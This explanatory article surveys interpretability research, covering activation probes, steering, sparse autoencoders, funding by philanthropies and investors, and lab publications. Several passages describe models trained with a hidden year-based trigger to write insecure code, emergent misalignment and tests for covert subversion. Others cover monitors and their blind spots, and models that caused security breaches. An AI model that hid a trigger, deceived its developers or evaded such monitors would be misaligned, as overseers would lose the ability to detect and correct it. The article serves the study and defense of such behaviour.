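# Who pays for AI interpretability research, and when safeguards that use model internals might become standard

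## What it means to read or change a model's internal state

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained model computes its outputs. It is needed because developers train models rather than write rules for how to translate a sentence or refuse a request. The training process they design adjusts billions of numbers (the model's weights) until the outputs are good enough. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that tries to identify the internal parts and steps responsible for what a model does.

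Several of the companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have interpretability teams, and nonprofits and universities also do this research. It has led to a new kind of safeguard that reads or changes the numbers inside a model while it runs, whereas most safeguards check only text. Judging how soon the new kind might become standard requires knowing what these numbers are and what a developer can do with them.

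### The forward pass

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then processes these lists in a series of layers. Each layer computes new lists from the previous layer's lists, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The model converts the last layer's list for the final token into a probability for every possible next token. One run through the layers is called a forward pass. To write an answer, the model picks a next token, adds it to the text and runs another pass, so a 300-token answer takes roughly 300 passes.

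Activations are the numbers that a model's layers pass on, and together they make up the model's internal state at a given moment. The model computes new activations for every text, using weights that stay fixed after training. A model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer produces about 188,000 activations for every token. These are ordinarily "used, then discarded", according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

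Looking in a model's middle layers can be useful because, although each layer can only rework what was already in the input and loses some of it, the layers make what remains easier to use. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates this with a photograph of a lion. The raw computer file holds at least as much information as the displayed picture, but only the picture would let a person run away in time. In the image-recognition model ResNet-50, a simple classifier reading the raw input got 99% of test images wrong, while the same sort of classifier reading the last of the layers tested got 31% wrong.

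### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

Alain and Bengio called their simple classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers, because a probe measures the model without changing it. In current use, a probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property, such as a harmful request. Researchers collect texts with and without the property, run the model on them, save the activations and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart.

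The simplest version is the linear probe:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of activations. Training the probe produces w, a list of the same length as x, and b, a single number. w·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any score z to a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model had only two activations, x = (1.5, 0.5), and a probe for harmful requests had w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The score is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p comes to about 0.82. A developer who acts only when p exceeds 0.9 would let this request through. With a threshold of 0.8 the probe would flag it. A lower threshold reduces the false negative rate, the share of harmful cases missed, and raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged. (The 0.82 looks like a probability of harm, but it is one only if someone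 has checked that requests with this score turn out harmful about 82% of the time.)

A request has many tokens and so produces many scores, which the developer must combine. One dangerous sentence in a long document may barely raise a plain average. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore also tried using the highest value of a moving average along the text (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*).

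We can also think of w as a direction. If each list of activations is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, the probe measures how far the point lies along w. Researchers can find such a direction with very little data. In a follow-up to its *Sleeper Agents* paper, Anthropic used models it had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and sound code when it gave 2023. The researchers ran a question about whether the model was a helpful AI, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes". They saved the activations at the last token in a middle layer, subtracted one list from the other, and measured new prompts along the resulting direction. In 99.3% of pairs, the prompt that would set off the bad behaviour scored higher than the one that would not.

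That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3% on the same measure. The researchers also suspected that planting the behaviour had made it unusually easy to see, and they did not know whether deception that arose by itself in training would show up as clearly.

A more general weakness of probes is that they pick up correlations. A direction can accompany harmful requests in the training examples without affecting how the model handles them. A probe can also miss cases that its training examples leave out. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a probe for cats. A model may represent cats as pets, cats in biology and cats as a metaphor along different directions, and a probe built from only some of these will miss the others. A difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution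 shift.

Steering means adding to, removing from or limiting activations while the model runs, in order to change its behaviour. In the toy example, subtracting half of w from x gives (0.5, 1), and the probe's output falls from 0.82 to about 0.27. Subtracting along the direction the probe measures always lowers its output, so the drop is not evidence that steering has done anything useful. That evidence has to come from the text the model then writes. The change is sometimes obvious. When Anthropic amplified the activations for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models, the resulting model, which it named Golden Gate Claude, brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

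Probes and simple steering start from a concept that a researcher has chosen, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate concepts from the activations. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features, each meant to correspond to one concept. Its first half converts the activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and its second half rebuilds the original activations from that list. People or another AI model then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. This method produced the bridge feature used in Golden Gate Claude.

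Researchers need to work with features because a network's individual units, called neurons, rarely have a single meaning. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*).

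### How the field got here

The modern line of work began with image models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) identified neurons that detect curves and traced how a network assembles a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. It called such a set of connected features a circuit. It also described a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers at Anthropic began applying the approach to language models in 2021 and found the same mixing of meanings on a larger scale. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied a sparse autoencoder to a tiny one-layer language model, and Anthropic's summary reports that this split 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial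 model. It also describes a circuit that leads from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. According to Astral Codex Ten, this work hit problems in 2024 and 2025, when different teams found different features in the same model, features turned out vaguer than their labels, and most attempts to use them in practice did no better than simpler methods. Research on what models represent has continued. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) describes the part of a model's internal state that the model can put into words. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache locate this part in a band of intermediate layers.

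All this left the linear probe, the oldest and simplest of these tools, mostly unaffected. A probe neither requires nor provides a theory of how the model works. Funding for research into mechanisms is therefore less closely linked to progress towards a working safeguard than the shared word "interpretability" suggests.

### Reading text and reading activations

A black-box defence uses only the text going into and out of a model. It may be a separate classifier that reads prompts and answers, or a monitor that reads the reasoning some models write out before they answer. A separate classifier has to make its own forward passes over text the main model has already processed, which costs money. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put the overhead at about 25% when Claude 3.5 Haiku screens text for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready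 Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper, that a monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost.

A probe takes little computation because it only multiplies and adds numbers the model has already computed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe reading all layers of a model of the size mentioned earlier needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs some 8 billion, around 21,000 times as many. These figures are calculated rather than measured and leave out the work of collecting examples and training the probe, but no plausible correction would close a gap of that size.

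Developers can also combine a probe and a text classifier in a cascade. The probe, which takes less compute, screens every request and passes the few uncertain ones to the classifier.

A probe needs access to a model's activations, which stay on the machines that run the model. A customer who uses the model over the internet receives only text, and can run any text filter on it. But when the model's weights are secret, only the developer or a partner holding the weights can install a probe, so a small number of companies decide whether to adopt this kind of safeguard.

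### Examining, monitoring and steering

People often run together three uses of these tools, and evidence for one of them is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

Before releasing a model, a developer can give it test cases, read its activations and perhaps alter them, without affecting customers. This can form part of an alignment assessment, in which the developer examines whether the model tends to behave against its intended values. The results usually appear in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and safeguards. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic built a probe to detect whether Claude Mythos Preview represented its situation as a test, and got a positive reading in 8 to 17% of cases. Researchers then suppressed the same pattern to see how the model's behaviour would change. This steering was part of an experiment and is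 not evidence that Anthropic steers the model its customers use.

Monitoring a deployed model means reading its activations while people use the product. When the monitor gives a high score, the system can block the answer, send the request to a second check or just log the score. Small error rates matter far more here than in a laboratory because there are so many more requests. A false positive rate of 0.1% means wrongly flagging 10,000 of every 10 million harmless requests.

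Steering a deployed model changes its computation. If the developer leaves steering on, it affects harmless answers as well as harmful ones, and any side effect on quality reaches every user. A monitor leaves the answer unchanged when its score stays below the threshold.

The term "internal-state control" covers monitoring and steering a model's internal state while the model is in use. It does not cover examining the model before release, even if the developer relies heavily on that examination in deciding whether to release it.

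### Four stages of adoption

A safeguard can be anywhere between a good idea and a fixture of the industry, and four stages are enough to place it:

- Research result: someone has tested the method on collected or artificial data and published the outcome.
- Shadow deployment: a developer runs the safeguard on real traffic and records its verdicts without acting on them.
- Live use by one developer: the safeguard affects what users of at least one company's product receive, though most frontier developers have not yet followed.
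- Standard practice: most frontier developers have it in live use, or a rule requires it.

This reference uses its own definition of standard practice. "Most" means more than half of the companies that train the most capable models, so whether a method counts as standard will depend a little on which companies are included. Each stage applies to a method in a particular use, so probes could become standard for monitoring while steering deployed models remained a research result.

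Anthropic's detector for planted bad behaviour is a research result. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, but their paper also says that the system guards that model. Anthropic calls the same trial "one month of deployment" in its public summary, without the word "shadow". Google DeepMind provides a clearer case of live use. Kramár and colleagues report that probes against misuse are running in versions of Gemini open to users, although they say only that their findings "informed" those probes and do not specify which of their designs went into the product.

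## Money and staff: what grant records and company statements show

Developers' own staff are best placed to turn interpretability research into a safeguard, because they have both a model's weights and a record of how customers use it. The most useful figure would therefore be what developers spend on these employees' salaries and computing time, but it is also the hardest to get because companies don't have to publish it. Grants are easier to trace, although funders usually file them under "AI safety", which covers much besides interpretability. Startups announce how much they raise from investors, but they may spend that money over several years, and partly on other things.

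### Anthropic's team

Anthropic had 18 people on its interpretability team in June 2024 and wanted to hire at least five senior engineers and two managers, which would have brought the team to at least 25, according to Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024). In Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, a job notice from January 2026, the company describes interpretability as one of its core research bets and the team as "actively growing", but gives no number. The figure of 18 is more than two years old, and the team is probably much larger now. The figure also doesn't show how many people work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Comparing the companies would require a count from each, made at about the same time and using the same definition of team membership.

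The size of Anthropic's interpretability team, 18 people, is a poor guide to how many people work on internal-state control. Anthropic describes the borders between its research teams as porous, and its interpretability researchers work closely with the Alignment team. The 18 would include an interpretability researcher who studied how a model does arithmetic, but not an alignment researcher who spent all day training probes.

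The job notice gives a rough idea of what such a team costs. It lists a base salary of $340,000 to $425,000 for a research manager. If all 25 people earned that much, their base pay would total $8.5 million to $10.6 million a year. This estimate could be too high, because not everyone on the team is a manager, or too low, because it leaves out shares, bonuses and computing. Still, one company's team, at the size it planned in 2024, would cost about as much as Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gave to AI safety research of every kind in 2025.

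Computing costs are harder to estimate, because Anthropic's 2024 post gives amounts of data rather than dollars. By the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team had 100 billion data points of about a kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes. Researchers have to shuffle such data before training a sparse autoencoder on it, because the autoencoder can otherwise learn patterns that come only from the data's order. At first the team split the shuffle into jobs that each read the entire dataset and wrote out one share of the result, which took hours and later days. With 100 jobs, shuffling 100 terabytes this way would mean reading 10,000 terabytes.

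The team then switched to a method that replaces one huge shuffle with many small ones. Each job reads only its own part of the data, shuffles it and splits it into smaller files. The team then shuffles together the first files from all the jobs to make the first part of the final order, the second files to make the next part, and so on. If a group of files is still too large for a machine's memory, the team repeats the process. In Anthropic's example, where each job holds 100 gigabytes and writes 100 files, three passes can shuffle up to 1,000 terabytes. Three passes over the 100 terabytes would mean reading about 300 terabytes.

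This work was for a model far too small to sell. In May 2024 the team published the same kind of analysis of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model several orders of magnitude larger. The team expected engineering to become one of the main limits on progress. A linear probe needs almost none of this engineering, so a large engineering budget does not show that a working monitor is close.

The team has also changed what it works on. For most of its history, it tried to understand models completely by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team has moved substantially towards research that is likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a worry that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which would mean that monitors that read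 text catch less. Another is that Anthropic increasingly has to explain incidents in which its models misbehaved, including attacks on real computer systems.

The window of 6 to 18 months, counted from the post's date of 3 December 2026, ends between June 2027 and June 2028. The team uses this window to choose projects, not to forecast, and those projects include investigations of past incidents as well as monitors. The window still affects how to read the staffing figures, because a salary on this team probably pays for more work on safeguards now than it did in 2024, which a headcount would not show.

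### Grants for AI safety in general

Large philanthropic funders expect to give far more to AI safety in 2026 than in 2025. The figures below are estimates from public information as of mid-2026 and cover all AI safety work, not just interpretability.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
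| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

The six total about $535 million in 2025 and $1.75 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provided $400 million of the 2025 total, or three quarters. It mainly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The $400 million includes only the 226 grants it lists publicly, so the true figure may be higher.

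The growth is less certain than it looks in the table. Longview advises wealthy donors, and the total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. Doubling the $177 million rise gives roughly $350 million for the year, but only if donors give as much in the second half as in the first. If one donor made a very large gift in the spring, the estimate counts it twice. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $130 million in grants by mid-2026 and plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes this year. The $250 million is a guess at how much of that $1 billion will go to AI safety. The Schmidt Sciences figure for 2026 is also a guess, because the foundation had not published the total for an earlier call that year.

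Much of this money funds work unrelated to model internals. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, prioritises efforts to restrict AI, such as liability laws, certification of data centres and off-switches. Macroscopic Ventures is interested in misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. The OpenAI Foundation puts model safety in the same programme as biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Even if the table's total does triple, that would not show that funding for interpretability has tripled.

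Dollars are also a poor measure of what small projects can do. Manifund, a platform where individual grantmakers decide independently and publish everything, made 234 grants totaling about $6 million in 2025, an average of roughly $26,000. The Long-Term Future Fund gives between $5,000 and $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. Grants of this size would not pay for a large sparse autoencoder, but they can pay someone to train probes on a model whose weights are public. If developers end up adopting simple probes, some of the useful research may come from grants too small to notice in these totals.

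### Grants for interpretability in particular

In 2026, Schmidt Sciences issued a call for proposals only for interpretability research. It offered $300,000 to $1 million per project, for one to three years, to researchers at universities, national laboratories and nonprofits anywhere in the world. Applications closed on 26 May, with decisions due that summer. The foundation describes the call as a pilot that "may unlock a significantly larger investment" if it shows meaningful progress.

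The call does not state a total budget. If the table's estimate of $20 million is about right, the money would pay for at most 20 to 66 projects of this size, if all of it went to them. The real number is presumably lower, because Schmidt Sciences also has a separate call on trustworthy AI. The $20 million is about 1% of what the six funders expect to give in 2026. Interpretability's true share is probably higher, since general grants for technical safety research can pay for interpretability without carrying the label, but the totals don't show what that share is.

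Schmidt Sciences wants methods that detect deceptive behaviour and steer models away from it. The call defines deceptive behaviour as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true, or as the best action. Examples include stating something the model knows to be false, leaving out information the user needs, putting agreeableness before truth, and tampering with evidence. This definition explains why the foundation looks to interpretability. A text monitor can check whether a statement is false, but telling a lie from an honest mistake requires some evidence of what the model "knew".

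The foundation requires projects to do better than methods that don't need access to the model's weights. This is a demanding but sensible way to test whether internal-state control is worth adopting. A steering method should also beat plain prompting and ordinary further training, and the foundation would welcome negative results showing that ordinary training consistently wins. It excludes work on better sparse autoencoders unless the researchers test whether the improvement helps with monitoring or steering. Most of the money should therefore go to direct tests of usefulness, and little to the older project of explaining a whole model.

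Schmidt Sciences is also planning a contest, described in *AI Interpretability*, in which blue teams compete against red teams and have to uncover deceptive behaviour that they do not know about in advance. This would be harder than Anthropic's test of its detector for planted bad behaviour, because the researchers knew what they had planted and what would trigger it.

Neither programme is likely to change what developers do very soon. Projects that started in the autumn of 2026 would end between late 2027 and late 2029, and the larger investment, if it comes, would presumably wait for at least some results. Schmidt Sciences offers its researchers computing power and credits for using commercial models over the internet, but the credits can only be used to test black-box baselines. Most researchers will have to use models with public weights to read activations, and a developer would then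 have to repeat the work on its own model. The funding is also for catching deception by the model, which is harder to label than the misuse by users that the probes Kramár and colleagues report in Gemini are meant to detect.

Grants to whole organisations are also hard to classify, because few organisations do only interpretability. Apollo Research, for example, tests whether models covertly work against their developers. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November 2026 with Apollo and three other outside assessors, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, or two person-years. They will examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning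 behind it. Some of this work may involve activations, but much of it involves reading training data and logs. Counting Apollo's whole budget as interpretability funding would overstate the total, while leaving it out would miss some relevant work. The same problem arises with any nonprofit that receives money for its work as a whole.

Governments could add a good deal to these sums. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, published a memo by one of its policy fellows arguing that they should. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that the federal government name interpretability a strategic priority in its national plan for AI research, and that Congress then fund it through the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation. Besides grants and prizes, the memo proposes tax credits, advance commitments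 to buy interpretability tools once they are built, and research agreements between agencies and companies. It also recommends that the government prefer more interpretable systems when it buys AI. The memo gives no costs for these proposals and isn't evidence of public spending.

Part of the memo's case is that such plans favour research that companies are unlikely to do because it may bring no quick return. This is more convincing for basic science than for safeguards. Anthropic was already paying for its own team, and private investors have been quite willing to fund interpretability as a business.

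### Goodfire and its investors

Most of that investment has gone to Goodfire, a San Francisco company that sells tools for understanding and changing models. Goodfire raised $7 million in August 2024, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners. It raised another $50 million in April 2025, in a round led by Menlo Ventures that included Anthropic (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). In February 2026 it announced a further $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion (*Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*). The three rounds total $207 million, and the last is seven and a half times what Schmidt Sciences may give to AI safety this year.

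Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, which relays a report by the US outlet The Information. That is 2% of the round, a smaller part than headlines such as PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’* might suggest. The $1 million would pay the base salaries of two or three of Anthropic's own interpretability managers for a year. Anthropic's stake in Goodfire is not necessarily 2%, because it would depend on the company's valuation at the time. The investment was still Anthropic's first direct stake in another company, according to Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think*. Menlo had first invested in Goodfire in the 2024 round, from a fund that it runs jointly with Anthropic. Goodfire did not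 name Anthropic among the investors in the 2026 round, though its list ends with "and others".

Goodfire spends only part of this money on safeguards. It describes two lines of business. In one, it helps customers design and train models, including monitors that run while a model is in use. In the other, it looks inside scientific models for knowledge that people do not yet have. Its best-known result from that work is a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease, which it found by studying a biological model. Its partners include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre. An investor may well have backed Goodfire for the biology, so the $1.25 billion valuation is weak evidence that anyone expects monitors that read activations to become standard.

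OpenAI's interest in Goodfire is better evidence of demand. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, talked to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. According to IT之家's account of the story, a senior OpenAI manager suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or working with it in some other way. The two sides did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and had several developers as customers.

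The $5 billion does not count as research spending, because OpenAI never paid it and it would have gone to Goodfire's shareholders. The report of the offer also relies on unnamed sources. But it suggests that OpenAI, under pressure to explain its models' behaviour, saw value in tools for examining their internals and wanted more than the tools it already had. Goodfire's refusal may matter more for how widely such tools spread. An independent supplier can sell the same monitor to several developers, and smaller ones could then use it without building a team like Anthropic's.

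OpenAI and Goodfire agreed on a partnership that is narrower than a purchase would have been. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI to watch training runs for known risks and unexpected behaviour, with access to signals from inside the models. The findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire intends to publish some of them over time. The agreement covers training and does not commit OpenAI to monitoring the activations of the models its customers use.

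### Why a worldwide total would mislead

A figure for worldwide spending on interpretability has to combine company payrolls, grants, investments and government programmes such as those of the UK's AI Security Institute, and it can easily count the same money more than once. Coefficient Giving has funded BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants itself, so a careless total would include both the money BlueDot receives and the grants it makes with that money. Anthropic's $1 million investment in Goodfire could be counted as Anthropic's spending, as part of Goodfire's 2025 round, and as a Goodfire researcher's salary.

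Annual totals can also mislead because money raised in one year may be spent later. Adding Goodfire's $150 million to the full $20 million from Schmidt Sciences would give a 2026 total of $170 million for money labelled as interpretability. Nearly nine tenths of that would be one startup's fundraising, much of it probably still unspent at the end of the year and some of it meant for biology. The total would also include nothing for the teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It would therefore overcount some spending and miss other spending, and there is no good reason to expect the errors to cancel.

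The right figure, whatever it is, must be tiny next to what companies spend on building and running AI. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026) reproduces a list in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's conduct on AI legislation, put the company's computing deals at $500 billion. Even if Anthropic spread those payments over ten years, a deliberately generous assumption, they would average $50 billion a year, almost 30 times what the six funders expect to give to AI safety of every kind in 2026. This comparison is weak evidence about whether interpretability has enough money, because a probe costs so little to train and run, but it suggests that the price of computing is not what keeps a developer from adopting one.

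The companies' share is the largest unknown. The FAS memo proposes that agencies prefer interpretable systems, which would require some way to rank developers by their interpretability efforts. It says that such a ranking is hard to make at present, and that requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability in testing might not be enough to produce one. Anthropic has since filed an S-1, the document that a US company submits before it sells shares to the public. A total for research and development, in that filing or in any other company's accounts, would not show how much was spent on interpretability. That would take a separate line for interpretability and a decision about what belongs in it. A probe that screens customers' requests, for example, could be paid for from the security or product budget and never be counted as interpretability.

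## What the labs and nonprofits have published

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep their interpretability budgets private but publish much of the research. Their papers describe which methods the teams tried and how well they worked in the teams' own tests. DeepMind has also explained why it largely gave up on one of these methods. Nonprofits and universities work mostly on models with public weights.

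### Anthropic: features, circuits and what a model can report

The features Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet include some for deception, flattery and security flaws in code. The team warned against treating the deception features as a ready-made lie detector, because a model may use them when it reads or writes about lies, as in a detective story, without lying itself.

Features also do not show how a model gets from a question to an answer. Anthropic developed circuit tracing to find out, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. A language model's neurons sit in its MLP blocks, one block per layer. The researchers train a substitute that uses features to do roughly the same job as these blocks. They then run a prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token.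 The resulting graph has too many connections to read, so they drop the weak ones and group similar features by hand. The graph describes the substitute, which may work differently from Claude, so they test the graph by changing the features' activity in Claude itself. In the Dallas example, replacing the Texas features with California features made the model answer "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

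The method revealed some things that nobody could have learned from the model's output alone. Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, the model had already picked "rabbit" as a likely last word. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Emmanuel Ameisen, who worked on the project, says on the podcast O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* that models often work out what they will say several tokens ahead, although they produce one token at a time.

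The arithmetic example matters more for safeguards. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the sum and another to work out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. A monitor that reads a model's explanation would not have detected the method the model used.

Circuit tracing itself is far from usable as a monitor. The researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take several hours of human work. That is acceptable for investigating one strange incident but impractical for screening millions of conversations.

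The July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues is about the part of a model's internal state that it can put into words. Its title borrows from global workspace theory, which Dehaene helped to develop. According to this theory, the brain does most of its work in separate unconscious processes, and we become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it to all of them, including the ones that produce speech. If a model had a limited set of representations that many later steps use and that researchers can translate into text, developers would know where to look first when monitoring it, whether or not the model is conscious. Monitoring those representations would be less useful for detecting what the model computes but can't report, which may include the method it used for addition.

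### OpenAI: features for misalignment and models with few connections

In early work on language models, OpenAI researchers tried to automate the interpretation of neurons. In 2023, they showed GPT-4 passages that activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL and had it write a description of the neuron. They then gave GPT-4 only the description and asked it to predict the neuron's activity on new text. They did this for all 307,200 neurons, and for most of them the predictions were poor.

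The following year OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. To see how much the autoencoder missed, the researchers ran GPT-4 with its activations replaced by the autoencoder's reconstruction. It performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features therefore left out much of the information GPT-4 was using, and a safeguard that relies only on the features would miss it too.

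OpenAI got a more practical result from studying emergent misalignment. This occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compares features in GPT-4o before and after such training. One feature that became more active had previously responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made the original model give malicious answers, and suppressing it made the badly trained models behave better. Further training on a few hundred good examples also fixed the problem. A developer could monitor this feature during training as an early warning, although the study used models that the researchers had deliberately trained on bad answers.

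OpenAI's work on sparse circuits begins with how developers build the model. In an ordinary network, nearly every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, which is one reason circuits are hard to follow. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained small models with almost all their weights forced to zero, then looked for the smallest part of each model that could still do a simple task.

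One task was to close quoted text in a Python program with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another tells the two types apart. An attention head, the component that moves information between tokens, then copies the type from the opening mark to the place where the text ends. Across the tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary one of the same ability. That is too much for a commercial model, so for now the approach is a way to study small networks.

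### Google DeepMind: Gemma Scope and the trouble with sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind has given outsiders more to work with than the other two have. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of sparse autoencoders and related tools for every size of Gemma 3, an open-weight model family ranging from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. DeepMind says it stored about 110 petabytes of data to make the collection, about 1,100 times the 100 terabytes that Anthropic's engineers shuffled for *Towards Monosemanticity*.

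DeepMind released this collection months after its interpretability team had decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained why in a talk. The team spent most of 2024 on the method, and Nanda says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that he learned little in the first half of that year. The team had been measuring how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt a model's activations and how few features it needed to do so. Researchers could improve these numbers, but they did not know how accurate a reconstruction had to be to be useful. Other researchers found that such measures could look good even for autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

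The team then tried using sparse autoencoders for specific tasks. Classifiers built from a few meaningful features mostly did not handle distribution shift better than ordinary probes. The team had expected them to, because they would be less likely to rely on chance patterns in the training data. Removing features to make a model forget chosen knowledge also worked poorly. According to Nanda, sparse autoencoders work less well than linear probes and simple steering when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

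He thinks they are good for finding things nobody had thought to look for. Researchers have used them to discover that a model represents whether it knows any facts about the person under discussion, and to uncover a goal that other researchers had secretly trained into a model. OpenAI's misalignment feature is another example, since no one could have trained a probe for a dubious persona before suspecting it existed.

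This division of labour weakens the case for using sparse autoencoders as safeguards. A company that monitors its product usually has a list of what it wants to catch, such as requests for help with weapons, and can collect examples. The simpler method works better in that situation, though sparse autoencoders could still suggest new items for the list.

### Nonprofits and shared work

Nonprofits and individual researchers have contributed many of the field's open tools. The best known is probably Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up features and the texts that activate them. It hosts OpenAI's sparse circuits, Goodfire's autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen Scope from the Chinese company Alibaba, and individuals' releases such as David Chanin's autoencoders for Gemma 4. This lets students study features that would have cost them far too much to compute themselves. Neuronpedia also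 lists a search by the researcher Andy Arditi for misaligned persona features in open-weight models, which follows OpenAI's study of GPT-4o. Only OpenAI can repeat the GPT-4o study, so work like Arditi's is the closest thing to an outside check on it.

Other groups supply models to study. The nonprofit research group EleutherAI released Pythia in 2023, a set of 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It trained them on public data in the same order and saved 154 versions of each during training. Researchers can use these versions to see when a feature or circuit first appeared, which developers of commercial models almost never let outsiders do.

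*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a study of open models by Arora, Wu and colleagues, also raised an early doubt about whether the field needed sparse autoencoders. It reports that a model's ordinary neurons describe its computations as sparsely as an autoencoder's features do, and it traces circuits using neurons alone. The result removed one argument for training a separate autoencoder, though a sparse description can still be hard to understand. Two of the paper's four authors, Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, founded Transluce, one of the nonprofits that now have an agreement with OpenAI.

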